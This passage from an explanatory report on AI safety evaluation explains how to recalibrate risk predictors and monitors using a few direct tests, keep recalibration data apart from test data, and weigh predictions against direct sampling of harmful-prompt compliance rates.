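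The team also needs to report how often the predictor gives an answer. A predictor that abstains on every difficult model can look very accurate while hardly reducing the cost of full tests.

### Recalibrating on a few direct tests

If a predictor ranks a new model's answers well but its probabilities are too high or too low, a few direct tests can correct them. Efthimiou and colleagues list three kinds of update: recalibration, such as adjusting the intercept; revision, which re-estimates some of the weights; and extension, which adds new inputs.

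Suppose a monitor predicts an average risk of 10 percent for a new model's answers, but people label 100 random answers and find that 20 are unsafe. The log-odds of 10 percent are −2.20 and those of 20 percent are −1.39, so the team adds about 0.81 to the log-odds of every prediction. This raises a prediction of 30 percent to 49 percent. If people had labelled only ten answers and found two unsafe, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6 to 51 percent, and the correction might make the predictions worse.

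Adjusting the intercept could have fixed much of EuroSCORE's error. But this adjustment leaves the ranking unchanged, so it could not have raised the brain-bleeding model's AUROC in the study where it was 0.52.

Alarm thresholds often need the same attention. At the four health systems that tested Epic's second version, the threshold needed to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37, even though each had tuned the model on its own patients. Michigan would have caught far fewer cases with Emory's threshold of 37 than with its own of 14.

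Answers used for recalibration cannot also serve as test data. Xu and colleagues apply the same rule to whole model versions. Once they use a version to update the thresholds, they treat it as development data, and the updated thresholds need a new test.

### When direct testing is enough

Testing a new model directly also gives an estimate of its safety, without any predictor. If a model complies with 30 percent of harmful prompts, a random sample of n prompts estimates this rate with a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / n). The best way to combine this estimate with a prediction is to weight each by the inverse of its squared error, assuming that the errors are independent and neither estimate is systematically too high or too low. The table gives the typical error in percentage points.

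| Prompts tested | Sample alone | With a predictor that misses by 15 points | With a predictor that misses by 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.5 | 10.4 | 4.7 |
| 50 | 6.5 | 5.9 | 4.0 |
| 200 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 2.7 |

A predictor that typically misses by 15 points is about as accurate as testing nine prompts directly, and one that misses by 5 points is about as accurate as testing 84. If a predictor's error is 5 points on known families but 15 on new ones, it saves a lot of testing on known families and almost none on new ones. Helm and colleagues' map also added little once they had tested 50 prompts directly. When prompts are cheap and the outcome is common, a team evaluating a new family should test a few hundred prompts directly.

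Even nine direct tests may take a lot of work, though, when each is a long agent task or needs a day of an expert's time. Rare outcomes are also hard to sample. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in a thousand, 50 sampled prompts will produce no dangerous answers 95 percent of the time. And a monitor has to judge every answer in live traffic, which a test on a sample of prompts cannot do.
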